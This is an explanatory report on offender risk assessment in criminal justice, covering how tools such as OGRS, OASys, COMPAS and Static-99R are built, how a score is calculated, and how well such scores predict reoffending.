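# Algorithmic and human judgement in offender risk assessment and rehabilitation

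## Offender risk assessment and the decisions it informs

Offender risk assessment means estimating how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime. Courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services use the estimate when they choose a sentence, a place in prison, a treatment programme, a release date or a level of supervision. The estimate is sometimes a professional's opinion, but often it is a risk score, a number that a fixed rule produces from facts about the person, such as age and past convictions. Agencies then sort the scores into risk bands such as low, medium and high.

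The estimate concerns recidivism, or reoffending, which means committing a new offence after a sentence or release. Many offences never come to light, so agencies count recorded ones, usually rearrests or reconvictions within a fixed period. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) runs prisons and probation in England and Wales. Under its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), last revised in March 2026, an offence counts as reoffending if the person commits it within two years and later receives a sanction for it. HMPPS also assesses the narrower risk of serious harm, meaning a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery would be difficult or impossible. A habitual shoplifter, for example, can be rated high risk for reoffending but low risk for serious harm.

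### One case, from court to supervision

When a Crown Court in England convicts a 24-year-old man of robbery, it will normally ask the Probation Service for a pre-sentence report before sentencing him. Section 30 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires one in adult cases unless the court thinks it unnecessary, and Robinson and Wolcke (2025), in *Pre-Sentence Reports*, count 99,009 in 2024. A probation officer interviews the man, gathers records from the police and other agencies, and calculates two scores that HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2025) requires in every report. These are the All Reoffending Predictor, which covers reoffending in general, and the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), which covers serious violent and sexual offences. The officer then recommends a sentence.

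The judge decides the sentence, but a risk estimate may tip the choice between prison and a community order or determine the order's conditions. A finding that the offender is dangerous can also lead to a longer sentence. Protection of the public is one of several purposes of sentencing listed in the Sentencing Act, along with punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and reparation. For a grave offence, the need for punishment can determine the sentence before anyone considers a risk score. The seriousness of the offence also limits what the probation officer may propose. Where a community order falls clearly outside the guideline range, HMPPS expects the pre-sentence report to recommend immediate custody unless the officer knows of substantial mitigation.

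In the year to March 2025, courts followed 88% of recommendations for immediate custody and 47% of those for community orders. Robinson and Wolcke caution against treating such figures as a measure of influence, because an officer who is good at guessing what the judge intends will also have a high rate of agreement. They also describe many reports as hurried. A full written report takes about 15 working days, while an oral one can take as little as an hour. When the probation inspectorate examined 490 reports from 2022–2023, it judged 63% of the full reports and 39% of the oral ones to be of sufficient quality. Haste probably affects the risk scores least, since most of the HMPPS predictors have a brief version that needs no interview, so officers are likely to rely more on the scores when they are rushed.

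Suppose the judge imposes four years. A prison offender manager, the member of staff responsible for the man's sentence, then has ten weeks to complete a fuller assessment with the Offender Assessment System (OASys). OASys combines an interview, a questionnaire that the prisoner fills in, staff ratings and several calculated scores. Prison staff use it when deciding his sentence plan, security category and temporary release, according to the Prison Reform Trust's advice sheet *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018, updated February 2026). They also have to consider escape, control and self-harm, which a reoffending score doesn't measure.

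The risk estimate works most like an entry requirement in decisions about treatment. Building Choices, a programme that is replacing many older ones, comes in two intensities. For the 26-session version, a prisoner must have at least a medium risk of reoffending and a medium level of criminogenic need, meaning changeable circumstances believed to contribute to offending, such as drug use. The 52-session version takes people with a high or very high risk and a high level of need. These thresholds fit the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model, under which treatment should match a person's risk level, criminogenic needs and way of learning. Punishment and deterrence are not considered, and someone who still denies their offence can take the course.

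His release depends more on the kind of sentence he receives than on anyone's assessment of him. A four-year sentence would usually be a standard determinate sentence, the ordinary fixed term. According to Clinks (2026), an umbrella body for criminal justice charities, such sentences will consist of custody, then a supervision period in the community, then a final licence stage from 1 October 2026. Legislation sets the release point, with exceptions for certain offences. Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Act information sheet September 2026* (2026) lists the exclusions that the Government announced in August 2026, which cover rape, manslaughter and several other crimes.

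If the judge had passed a life sentence, the Parole Board would instead decide whether to release the man once he had served his minimum term, or tariff, which covers punishment and deterrence. The Board would read his OASys assessment and consider whether it was still necessary to confine him to protect the public. This decision comes closer than any other in the case to depending on risk alone.

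After release, a community offender manager supervises the prisoner. Clinks' *Sentencing Act 2026 next stage implementation* explains that from 1 October 2026 the intensity of supervision must match risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, so that probation can concentrate its staff on fewer people. The manager also assigns him one of four levels of risk of serious harm, from low to very high. He can be recalled to prison at any point during supervision if the probation service cannot manage him safely.

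### Three ways of judging risk

*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) describes three ways to reach an estimate in forensic psychiatry, and everyone in this chain could use one of them.

Unstructured clinical judgement is a professional's estimate of risk made without a prescribed list of factors or a rule for combining them. It is quick and can be tailored to the individual, but the method varies between clinicians, and sometimes between patients of the same clinician.

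An actuarial tool turns listed factors into a score by a fixed formula, with no discretion in combining them. Some discretion may remain in assessing the individual factors. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, can include items that a clinician has to judge before the formula is applied.

In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a prescribed list of factors and then decides the risk level personally instead of deriving it from a total score. The HCR-20, for example, lists historical, clinical and risk-management items for violence. The assessor marks each item as absent, partly present or present, and may add items specific to the case. The assessor then explains in writing how the factors could combine to produce violence, against whom and how soon, before rating the risk as low, medium or high.

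Real systems combine these methods. Under the HMPPS guidance, an officer starts from a calculated score, considers risk and protective factors in the individual case, judges how immediate the danger is, and then sets the level of risk of serious harm. In one worked example, a prisoner's CSRP falls in the medium band. He has been fighting in custody and had a makeshift weapon in his cell, but none of this led to a conviction, so the score doesn't count it. The officer concludes that serious offending could happen at any time, which is HMPPS's wording for high risk, so the assessment contains a medium actuarial score and a high professional rating.

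### The vocabulary of prediction

Static factors are facts that treatment cannot change, such as past convictions. Dynamic factors are circumstances that can change, such as drug use, housing or employment. According to HMPPS, static factors typically have the stronger association with reoffending. This is a difficulty for rehabilitation, which can only change dynamic factors.

The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends in the period studied. It can be very small. Fewer than 0.5% of the people HMPPS manages go on to commit an offence serious enough for an official review. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that accuracy is a poor measure when base rates are low. If under 5% of a group reoffend, a tool that predicts "no reoffending" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but is useless, because it identifies none of the people who reoffend.

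Researchers therefore rely on two other measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates of reoffending. If a tool is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. A tool can have a high AUC but poor calibration. For example, doubling every probability a well-calibrated tool produces would make the percentages wrong without changing how it ranks people. The Ministry of Justice checks its own tools on both measures.

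An agency that sets a threshold between risk bands can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person classed as high risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person classed as low risk who does. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of threshold a normative matter. In England, a "high" CSRP begins at a 3% chance of a serious offence within two years, while a "high" score on the Violent Reoffending Predictor, which covers all violent offences including minor ones, begins at 60%. If the CSRP is well calibrated, at least 93 of every 100 people in its high band (3% to 6.89%) will have no proven serious offence in that time. This many false positives is tolerable if the label leads to more frequent appointments, but much harder to defend if it leads to more years in prison.

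### From parole tables to four generations

Scoring offenders is almost a century old. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published tables for predicting who would break parole in Illinois. He had compared 3,000 paroled men on 21 facts, and gave a man one point for each fact associated with a lower rate of violation. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in most of the studies he reviewed.

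Writers on probation usually divide offender risk assessment into four "generations". The first is unstructured professional judgement. *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction*, an article from FAIR-PReSONS, a European project that is building a new tool, equates this with gut feeling. HM Inspectorate of Probation dates the second generation, actuarial scales, to the 1970s to 1990s, although Burgess had used much the same method fifty years earlier. Third-generation tools, from the 1990s and 2000s, added dynamic factors. Current, fourth-generation tools link the assessment to treatment and case management.

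The word "generation" is misleading because it suggests that each generation of tools replaced and outperformed the last. The inspectorate accepts that second-generation scales can predict well, but criticises most of them for not indicating how serious or imminent an offence might be, or what risk remains after treatment. Later tools met a demand for help with planning, and a tool may be better for planning without predicting any better.

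### The tools in use

| Tool | Where | Main decisions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) | United States | Sentencing, prison placement, supervision | Actuarial; commercial, with limited public documentation |
| LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised) and its successor LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory) | Canadian in origin, used in many countries | Treatment and supervision, sometimes sentencing | Actuarial score; LS/CMI adds a case plan |
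| OASys, with OGRS (Offender Group Reconviction Scale) | England and Wales | Sentence plans, prison category, parole, supervision | Structured assessment by staff, with actuarial scores inside it |
| PSA (Public Safety Assessment) | United States | Release before trial | Actuarial; nine factors |
| PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) | United States, federal prisons | Programmes, eligibility for earlier release | Actuarial |
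| OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) | Built on Swedish data, used in the Netherlands | Probation advice and supervision | Actuarial |
| Static-99R | Canada, United States and elsewhere | Treatment and supervision of men convicted of sexual offences | Actuarial; static factors only |
| HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management scales) | Canadian in origin, used in forensic psychiatry in many countries | Detention, discharge and management of people who may be violent | Structured professional judgement |

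The PSA assesses people awaiting trial, so it predicts missed court dates as well as new arrests. The table includes it because some of the best research on how judges respond to scores comes from bail hearings. The English tools are changing. The Prison Reform Trust's advice sheet, updated in February 2026, still describes OGRS, which estimates reoffending from age, gender and criminal history, while the guidance that HMPPS revised a month later uses the newer predictors.

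Most of the actuarial tools are simple weighted sums, in which each factor carries a number of points and the points are added up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest a roughly linear formula of this kind, and that the PSA's weights appear to be rounded results from a standard statistical regression. Machine learning, in which a computer searches for the best-predicting pattern instead of fitting a form that a researcher chose, is rarely used. They found one deployment, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which used a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. Their review draws mainly on American research, so it may not cover every deployment. The campaign group Statewatch says in *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* that OASys uses machine learning. HMPPS says that actuarial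 instruments in general may use it, but describes its own predictors as adding up weightings and converting the result into a percentage, which sounds much more like a weighted sum.

Whether such tools count as artificial intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a report from the research institute RAND, chose a definition broad enough to take in rule-based scoring, and COMPAS, the PSA and the LSI-R all appear in it. They sort the field into five categories by function:

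- risk assessment and prediction
- surveillance, monitoring and identification
- analysis and decision support
- operations and case management
- training, treatment and services

The risk category includes scores for individuals, forecasts of where crime will occur, systems that flag suspected gang members, and tools that match people to services. Warren and colleagues consider it the most mature and most widely deployed of the five categories. They rate individual risk tools as high in "equity risk", meaning that the design and use of a tool make unequal effects between groups likely. The rating does not record measured effects. Agencies generally present these tools as advisory, with a human decision-maker keeping formal authority, but the RAND team judges that the outputs often shape the outcome anyway.

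Newer software is arriving alongside risk scores. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) list proposed uses of AI in the Probation Service, including transcription, summarising, sentence planning and early identification of reoffending risk. According to *Prisons and probation*, part of the British government's roadmap for digital government, the government launched a digital sentence plan called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths across the country in April 2026, together with a tool called Justice Transcribe. As of May 2026, Warren and colleagues knew of no criminal justice tool whose makers claimed it could plan and act towards a goal on its own.

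## How a risk score is calculated

Most actuarial tools are weighted sums, so their developers have to decide what to predict, which facts to add up and how much each fact should count. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) is a convenient example because the Ministry of Justice has published a full set of weights for one version, OGRS4/G (G for general reoffending), in Moore's *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (2015).

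Probation offices never began using OGRS4/G. In *Revalidation*, a Ministry check of its own predictors, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) explain that there were not enough resources to introduce it and that staff were still using its predecessor, OGRS3. The Ministry does use OGRS4/G in its statistics, to adjust national reoffending rates for changes in the mix of offenders (*Technical guide to proven reoffending*).

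### Choosing the outcome

OGRS4/G predicts proven reoffending within two years, counting cautions as well as convictions. Because courts are slow, the researchers waited a further year for cases to finish before counting proven reoffences.

The size of a risk score depends largely on which outcome the tool predicts. The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) follows 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in the second half of 2018. Within two years, 45.07% had a proven reoffence of any kind, 27.63% had a violent one, and 2.13% had one of the serious violent or sexual offences that the Ministry predicts separately. The same person can therefore score near 50% on one tool and near 2% on another without either score being wrong.

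The names of outcomes can also mislead. "Violent" reoffending in the OGRS4 research includes criminal damage, harassment and being drunk and disorderly, so a "30% risk of violence" covers much more than assault.

### Collecting past cases and selecting facts

The OGRS4 researchers used the Police National Computer, the criminal records database for England and Wales, to identify 1,809,301 people who were cautioned, sentenced or released from custody between March 2005 and March 2008. They fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, because a formula always looks more accurate on the cases used to build it. About three-quarters of the sample had received only a caution, a discharge or a fine for the current offence, so the weights are based largely on people who were not in prison or on probation at the time.

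The researchers chose inputs largely for convenience, using only facts that an officer or clerk could quickly copy from a printout of someone's criminal record: gender, a few ages and dates, the type of offence, and the number of earlier cautions and convictions. They therefore excluded drug use and housing from the start, however well these might predict. Software could then derive more elaborate measures from the recorded facts, but the researchers ruled out neural networks and similar "black box" methods because they wanted practitioners to be able to follow an explanation of the model.

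Within those limits, the researchers looked for patterns in reoffending. People sanctioned for welfare fraud had an 8% reoffending rate, against about 25% for other fraud, so the researchers gave welfare fraud its own category. The pace of offending also mattered, as well as the amount. Among people with two sanctions (convictions or cautions) in a single year, 45% reoffended, compared with 7% of those whose two sanctions were at least 20 years apart. The researchers then removed terms that were not statistically significant and chose a simpler version where a complicated one seemed to fit the sample too closely. Moore describes this last step as expert judgement. The designers used considerable discretion in building the formula, although its users have none in combining the facts.

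### Estimating the weights

Logistic regression, the method behind OGRS4/G, is a way of turning a weighted sum into a probability. A sum can come out at any number, positive or negative, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and takes their logarithm. An event with a 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Likelier events have positive log-odds and unlikelier ones negative. If $z$ is the weighted sum, the probability is

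$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. To find the weights, a computer searches for the set that makes the actual outcomes of the 1.2 million people in the construction sample most probable.

Each weight is how much a fact shifts the log-odds of reoffending when the other facts stay the same. Theft has a weight of 0.132, which multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.14 compared with the average offence category. Welfare fraud has a weight of −0.835, which multiplies them by about 0.43. The weights measure associations, so a fact can have a large weight without causing anyone to offend.

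### One man's score

Take a man of 30 who has just received a community order for theft. His first sanction came when he was 18, and this is his fifth. For people with three or more sanctions, OGRS4/G includes a measure of tempo, the natural logarithm of

$$\frac{\text{number of sanctions}}{\text{age at current sanction} - \text{age at first sanction} + 26}$$

which for him is ln(5/38), or −2.028. The weight on tempo for men is 1.038. Age enters through a curve with four terms (age, age squared, age cubed and age to the fourth power), which together give −6.211 for a man of 30.

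| Part of the formula | His value | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | Same for everyone | 7.983 |
| Age, for an adult man | 30 | −6.211 |
| Type of offence | Theft | 0.132 |
| Tempo of offending | −2.028 × 1.038 | −2.106 |
| Number of sanctions | 5 × −0.0083 | −0.041 |
| Months since sentence without reoffending | 0 | 0 |
| **Total ($z$)** | | **−0.243** |

Putting −0.243 into the equation gives a probability of 44.0%. The formula predicts that 44 of every 100 men with this age and record will have a proven reoffence within two years. Nothing else about him affects the answer, including whether he has a job or how much he stole. The percentages here are slightly approximate, because the printed weights give results about one percentage point below those in the compendium's own adult examples.

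If this were his sixth sanction instead of his fifth, his score would be 48.5%. If he were 35, still with five sanctions and the first at 18, his score would be 37.8%. About half of that fall comes from the age curve and the rest from tempo, since five sanctions in 17 years is a slower pace than five in 12.

Time without a new offence makes a bigger difference. If he has not reoffended a year after sentence, his score is 29.3%. People who are going to reoffend often do so early, so those who have not reoffended are increasingly people who were less likely to. In the OGRS4 research, 43% of people reoffended within two years of sentence or release, but among those who had gone three years without an offence, only 14% reoffended in the next two. Craik and colleagues found in 2024 that neither the general nor the broad violence predictor in use took offence-free time into account. Staff calculated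 those scores when someone entered the community, when everyone has zero offence-free months. An officer who relied on the original score a year later would have overestimated the risk for someone who had not reoffended.

### Points instead of percentages

Older tools had to work with pencil and paper, and many still assign whole points. Static-99R, for men convicted of sexual offences, has ten items whose scores an assessor can add up by hand. To convert the total into a probability, the assessor looks it up in a table showing how often men with that total reoffended in earlier studies. The developers revise the table as they add new samples, so a man's percentage can change while his total stays the same.

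A points tool can begin with the same kind of regression. In *The Construction and Validation of the OASys Violence Predictor*, Howard and Dixon fitted a logistic model to data on 15,918 convicted offenders, then converted the results into a 100-point scale for staff to use.

Sorting a continuous fact such as age into brackets keeps a tool simple, but it can make scores change abruptly when a person moves from one bracket to the next. On Static-99R, a man loses two points when he turns 60. OGRS3 also used age brackets, and practitioners complained that scores dropped suddenly as people moved into an older one. For a young man first sanctioned at 13, with eight previous sanctions and a current public order offence, the OGRS3 score was 87% at 17 and 78% at 18. The smooth curve in OGRS4/G reduced that nine-point drop to four, from 84% to 80%.

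### Setting the bands

The last step is to divide the scores into bands, but the regression does not determine where each band should begin. Suppose an agency decides that high risk begins at 50%. The man in the example is below that threshold with five or six sanctions, but a seventh raises his score from 48.5% to 52.2%. The increase is small, but he may now face a different programme or more frequent supervision.

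Designers set the threshold for "high" risk at very different levels. It is 19.6% on Static-99R, but 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, the tool used by the Dutch probation service. Part of the gap arises because recorded sexual reoffending is much rarer than reoffending in general. Its rate is roughly one in ten over five years, so 19.6% is about double the usual figure. It is also reasonable to act on a smaller chance of a graver offence, as HMPPS does with its 3% and 60% thresholds. Where to set the threshold is still a value judgement, and a judge who reads only the word "high" can't tell which threshold was used, or even whether most people in the band reoffend. On Static-99R, a man at the bottom of the high band has about an 80% chance of *not* being recorded as reoffending. A report to a court should therefore give the percentage, the offence and the period alongside the band.

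### Where the officer's judgement enters

Officers have little to interpret in OGRS, but someone still has to classify the offence and enter the dates. If a prisoner has no confirmed release date, staff should use the earliest plausible one under the guidance, and the score depends on the prisoner's age on that date.

OASys, the wider assessment system, depends much more on the person doing the interview. The officer rates the extent of the offender's problems in areas such as accommodation, employment, alcohol, thinking and attitudes. Statewatch found from a Ministry of Justice spreadsheet that two OASys calculators, the General reoffending Predictor (OGP) and the Violence Predictor (OVP), then build on the OGRS3 score. OVP combines static factors with the officer's ratings to produce a percentage, which the officer later consults when judging the risk of serious harm. Professional judgement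 therefore comes both before and after the formula, and the percentage is only a partly independent check on the officer's impression, because that impression helped to produce it.

The interview ratings do seem to improve predictions. Craik and colleagues say that the Ministry's models perform better when they include dynamic factors. However, *Estimating the Effects of Secure Services on Reconviction* tested whether social and clinical facts would improve an earlier version, OGRS-2, for patients leaving secure psychiatric services, an unusual group, and judged them redundant. The ratings also take time to collect. Of the 81,258 people in the Ministry's 2018 group, only 44,684 had a full OASys assessment, so OVP scores could not be calculated for the other 45%. As of 2024, the general reoffending score in operational use, OGRS3, did not use any of the officer's ratings. OGP did, but it predicted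 only non-violent, non-sexual offences, and no HMPPS process used that prediction.

Because OVP uses ratings, its reliability depends partly on whether two officers would rate the same person the same way. The designers of OASys knew this was a concern. *Offender Assessment System* (Howard, 2006), which evaluated a pilot that ran from November 1999 to April 2000, recommended testing whether assessors were consistent with each other. The AUCs published for the finished predictors don't measure this consistency, because a validation study compares scores based on the recorded ratings with what happened next and doesn't have a second officer repeat the interview. A tool can therefore rank thousands of people tolerably well while an individual's score still depends on who assessed him. That is a reason to trust the criminal-record part of an OASys score more than the part that comes from an interview.

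### Convictions stand in for offending

A formula can only learn from the outcomes in its data, which are official records. The gap between these records and the behaviour of interest is often called the label problem.

Francis, Soothill and Humphreys (2007) pointed out in *Development of a reoffending measure using the Police National Computer database* that a conviction can come long after the offence. An offence from before the follow-up period may therefore reach court during it and look like reoffending. Researchers can avoid this by using the date of the offence, as the OGRS4 team did. Imprisonment is harder to correct for. In the Ministry's 2018 group, almost 20% dropped out of the two-year follow-up for serious offences, typically because they had gone back to prison, and half of those did so within 72 days. They had far less time to commit a recorded offence in the community, so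 the raw serious reoffending rate of 2.13% probably understates what the rate would have been if everyone had stayed out for two years.

Differences in policing can distort both a risk score and the data used to check it. Oregon publishes the contents of its Public Safety Checklist, which estimates the probability that someone will be reconvicted of a felony or rearrested for an offence against a person or property. Seven of its 15 inputs concern arrests, including the number in the last five years. Two men may behave identically, but if one lives where police patrol more heavily and is arrested more often, his score will be higher. The same patrols also make it more likely that police will arrest him again, which counts as reoffending. His higher score would therefore look correct in a validation study, even though both men committed the same number of crimes.

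Using convictions instead of arrests excludes some people who had done nothing wrong, but it also misses more actual offences, and a conviction still depends on someone deciding to investigate. Neither record shows how much of the difference between two scores reflects conduct and how much reflects enforcement. Where policing differs between racial groups, this raises a question of unequal treatment as well as accuracy.

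The records also contain mistakes. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. They checked a sample of decisions that no simple model of the judge could explain. Every one involved a data or form error, charges from outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or details of the case that the structured data left out. A risk score calculated from such records would have the same errors and gaps. In the worked example, one conviction entered by mistake would add 4.5 percentage points.

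### Simple formulas and machine learning

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning does better than a weighted sum as mixed. Machine learning can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but they explain that its advantage depends on complicated patterns, which are common in images, sound and text but less so in a short list of ages, charges and past convictions. Manchanda and colleagues go further and say that black-box models have not been shown to be better than interpretable ones in criminal justice. They aren't neutral, because they also oppose black boxes on constitutional grounds, but they agree with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi on the main point.

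The OGRS4 results fit this pattern, although every model in them was a regression. OGRS4/G replaced the age brackets with curves, treated first-time, second-time and repeat offenders differently, and was fitted to over a million cases. Across all cases its AUC was 0.770, against 0.750 for OGRS3. Adding only offence-free time to the OGRS3 score raised its AUC to 0.759, nearly half of that improvement. For people at the very start of their sentence or release, when staff normally calculated the score, the new model was barely better than the old one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.795.

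The comparisons that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite date from 2017 to 2021 and provide little evidence about what a newer system might achieve with thousands of pages of case notes. But for the data that most current tools use, there is no good reason to accept a formula nobody can follow in the hope of better predictions.

### Public and secret formulas

COMPAS is harder to examine because its owner, Equivant, discloses little about it. The reconstructions suggest that its formula is roughly linear, in which case the secrecy protects Equivant's product but hides no remarkable method. Defendants still cannot work out how much a disputed fact added to their scores, a complaint that Eric Loomis took to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

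Outsiders can check OGRS4/G for errors because its weights are published. The compendium prints a term of +5.479 for boys under 18. With that term, the formula gives the 17-year-old described above a probability of almost exactly 100%, but the compendium reports 84%. With a minus sign the formula gives 83%, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint. The weight on the number of sanctions is also described as positive in the text but listed as negative in the table, and the worked examples fit the negative weight better.

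A misprint in a research report harms nobody if the software is right, but the software can also be wrong when the printed formula is correct, as the Dutch probation service found with OxRec. Publishing the weights makes it possible to find such a fault, provided that somebody runs real cases through both the formula and the software and compares the results.

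## How well risk scores predict reoffending

A risk formula can be public and correctly programmed and still predict badly. In validation studies of commonly used tools, the AUC usually falls between about 0.6 and 0.75. Tools in that range clearly predict better than a coin toss, which would have an AUC of 0.5, but they still get many individual predictions wrong.

### The main reviews

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed counts of right and wrong predictions. It combines 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people (the paper's title gives 24,827), of whom 23.7% offended over an average of about four years. The samples covered nine tools, including the LSI-R, Static-99, HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG). In the table, "flagged" means rated at moderate or high risk.

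| | Tools for violence | Tools for sexual offences | Tools for any offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Reoffenders who were flagged | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Non-reoffenders who were rated low risk | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Flagged people who reoffended (median) | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Low-risk people who did not reoffend (median) | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| Base rate (median) | 32% | 17% | 28% |

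Over half of the samples in the last column used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, originally a test for a personality disorder. Only people above its cut-off for psychopathy counted as flagged, which helps to explain why these tools missed so many reoffenders.

The 91% for violence should be compared with the 68% of people in a typical sample who would not have been violent anyway. The tools achieved it by flagging most people. Among 1,000 people with a 32% base rate, they would flag about 730 and rate 270 as low risk, of whom about 26 would go on to be violent. Such a threshold is reasonable for deciding who needs no further attention, but it flags far too many people to be used for deciding whom to lock up. For offending in general, the 76% is hardly better than the 72% achieved by calling everybody low risk. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these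 tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of sentencing tools, with 597,665 participants, in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*. They relied mainly on the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no developer of the tool among the authors. The AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R, which had the most evidence, had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69 in six studies. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a tool for people under federal supervision in the United States, had a higher AUC of 0.73, but only two studies had tested it.

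Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 studies as having a high risk of bias. One common reason was that American researchers could often search only their own state's records, so someone who moved to another state and reoffended there would be counted as not having reoffended. But the rating checklist comes from medicine, and the reviewers accept that it may be too strict for research on crime.

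Pretrial tools predict about as well as sentencing tools. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) covers 11 studies of six tools, found in the literature up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of its AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. Desmarais and colleagues call the results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues describe a similar range for sentencing tools as poor to moderate. These labels have no agreed scale, so a court or agency should ask for the AUC.

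The results are much the same for psychiatric patients leaving secure hospitals. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies with 10,460 patients. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the VRAG, and 0.64 for Static-99. The historical items of the HCR-20 alone scored 0.72, so there is no sign here that the clinical and risk-management items improved the prediction, although the two figures come from partly different studies. The VRAG-R, a 2013 revision of the VRAG, has a pooled AUC of 0.72 for violence and 0.65 for sexual reoffending.

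Newer research has not changed this picture much. When Dyevre and Shahvaroughi surveyed the field in 2026, they still took their figures on accuracy from the 2012, 2021 and 2022 reviews. (They describe the 2012 figures as averages with confidence intervals, but these are medians, with ranges that show how much the individual studies varied.)

Scores for predicting heart disease have AUCs in a similar range. The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues cites 0.57 to 0.86 for the Framingham score and 0.76 to 0.79 for QRISK, both of which doctors use. Wrongly classing someone as high risk can do more harm in criminal justice, however, because an offender may spend longer in prison as a result, whereas a patient may take an unnecessary pill.

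### What the errors look like among 1,000 people

Suppose a tool correctly flags 65% of the people who will reoffend and correctly clears 65% of those who won't. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.7 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The table shows the results of applying the tool to 1,000 people at three base rates of reoffending.

| Base rate | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Reoffenders cleared | Others cleared | Flagged people who reoffend | Cleared people who reoffend |
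|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 343 | 7 | 637 | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 65 | 315 | 35 | 585 | 17% | 6% |
| 40% | 260 | 210 | 140 | 390 | 55% | 26% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows, but the flag means something quite different in each. When reoffending is rare, the non-reoffenders are so numerous that 35% of them is far more people than 65% of the reoffenders. If $b$ is the base rate, the share of flagged people who reoffend is

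$$\frac{0.65\,b}{0.65\,b + 0.35\,(1-b)}$$

The 2% row is close to the recorded two-year rate for serious violent and sexual offences in England and Wales, which was 2.13% in the Ministry of Justice's 2018 group.

Some critics of bail tools argue that violent crime before trial is too rare for anyone to predict reliably. In another article on pretrial assessment, Desmarais et al. reply that the tools predict it much better than chance. The results for this tool partly support both views. Even at a base rate of 2%, the people it flags are more than three times as likely to reoffend as those it does not flag, but 96% of the people it flags do not reoffend.

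Suppose a court adds two years in prison for everyone the tool flags. At a 10% base rate, 380 people serve the extra time, and 315 of them would not have had a recorded reoffence. Another 35 people who do reoffend get no extra time. A stricter threshold only partly solves this. If the agency raised it until only 10% of non-reoffenders were flagged, the tool would flag about 30 reoffenders and 90 others. Three-quarters of the flagged group would still be non-reoffenders, and the tool would miss about 70 of the 100 reoffenders.

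At a 40% base rate, most of the 470 people flagged reoffend, but 210 do not. The tool also does not predict how serious the new offences will be. A 55% chance of another shoplifting conviction is a weak reason for a long sentence, whatever the AUC. Scores of this quality should not by themselves justify extra years in prison.

The case for diverting low-risk people from prison or close supervision is stronger. At a 10% base rate, 585 of the 620 people whom the tool clears do not reoffend. The other 35 do, compared with about 62 in a randomly chosen group of the same size. The agency can also correct a mistaken diversion by increasing supervision later, but it cannot give back time spent in prison. However, the reoffending rate among people rated "low risk" depends on the base rate of the group assessed. At a 40% base rate, more than a quarter of the people cleared reoffend, so an agency needs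 to know the actual rate in the low band before it decides how little supervision is enough.

### Good rankings with wrong percentages

All of this assumes that the agency knows how often people in each band reoffend. It can't learn that from the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every predicted percentage were doubled.

The percentages are often wrong when a tool is used in a new place. If its developers built it where 40% of people reoffend and an agency uses it where only 20% do, the same facts may still pick out the riskier people, but the percentages will be too high. Changes in policing or the law can have the same effect. Bands are affected too. Fazel and colleagues give the example of a tool with a 50% cut-off for high risk. The actual reoffending rate among people above the cut-off might be 30% or 70%, and the AUC alone would not show which.

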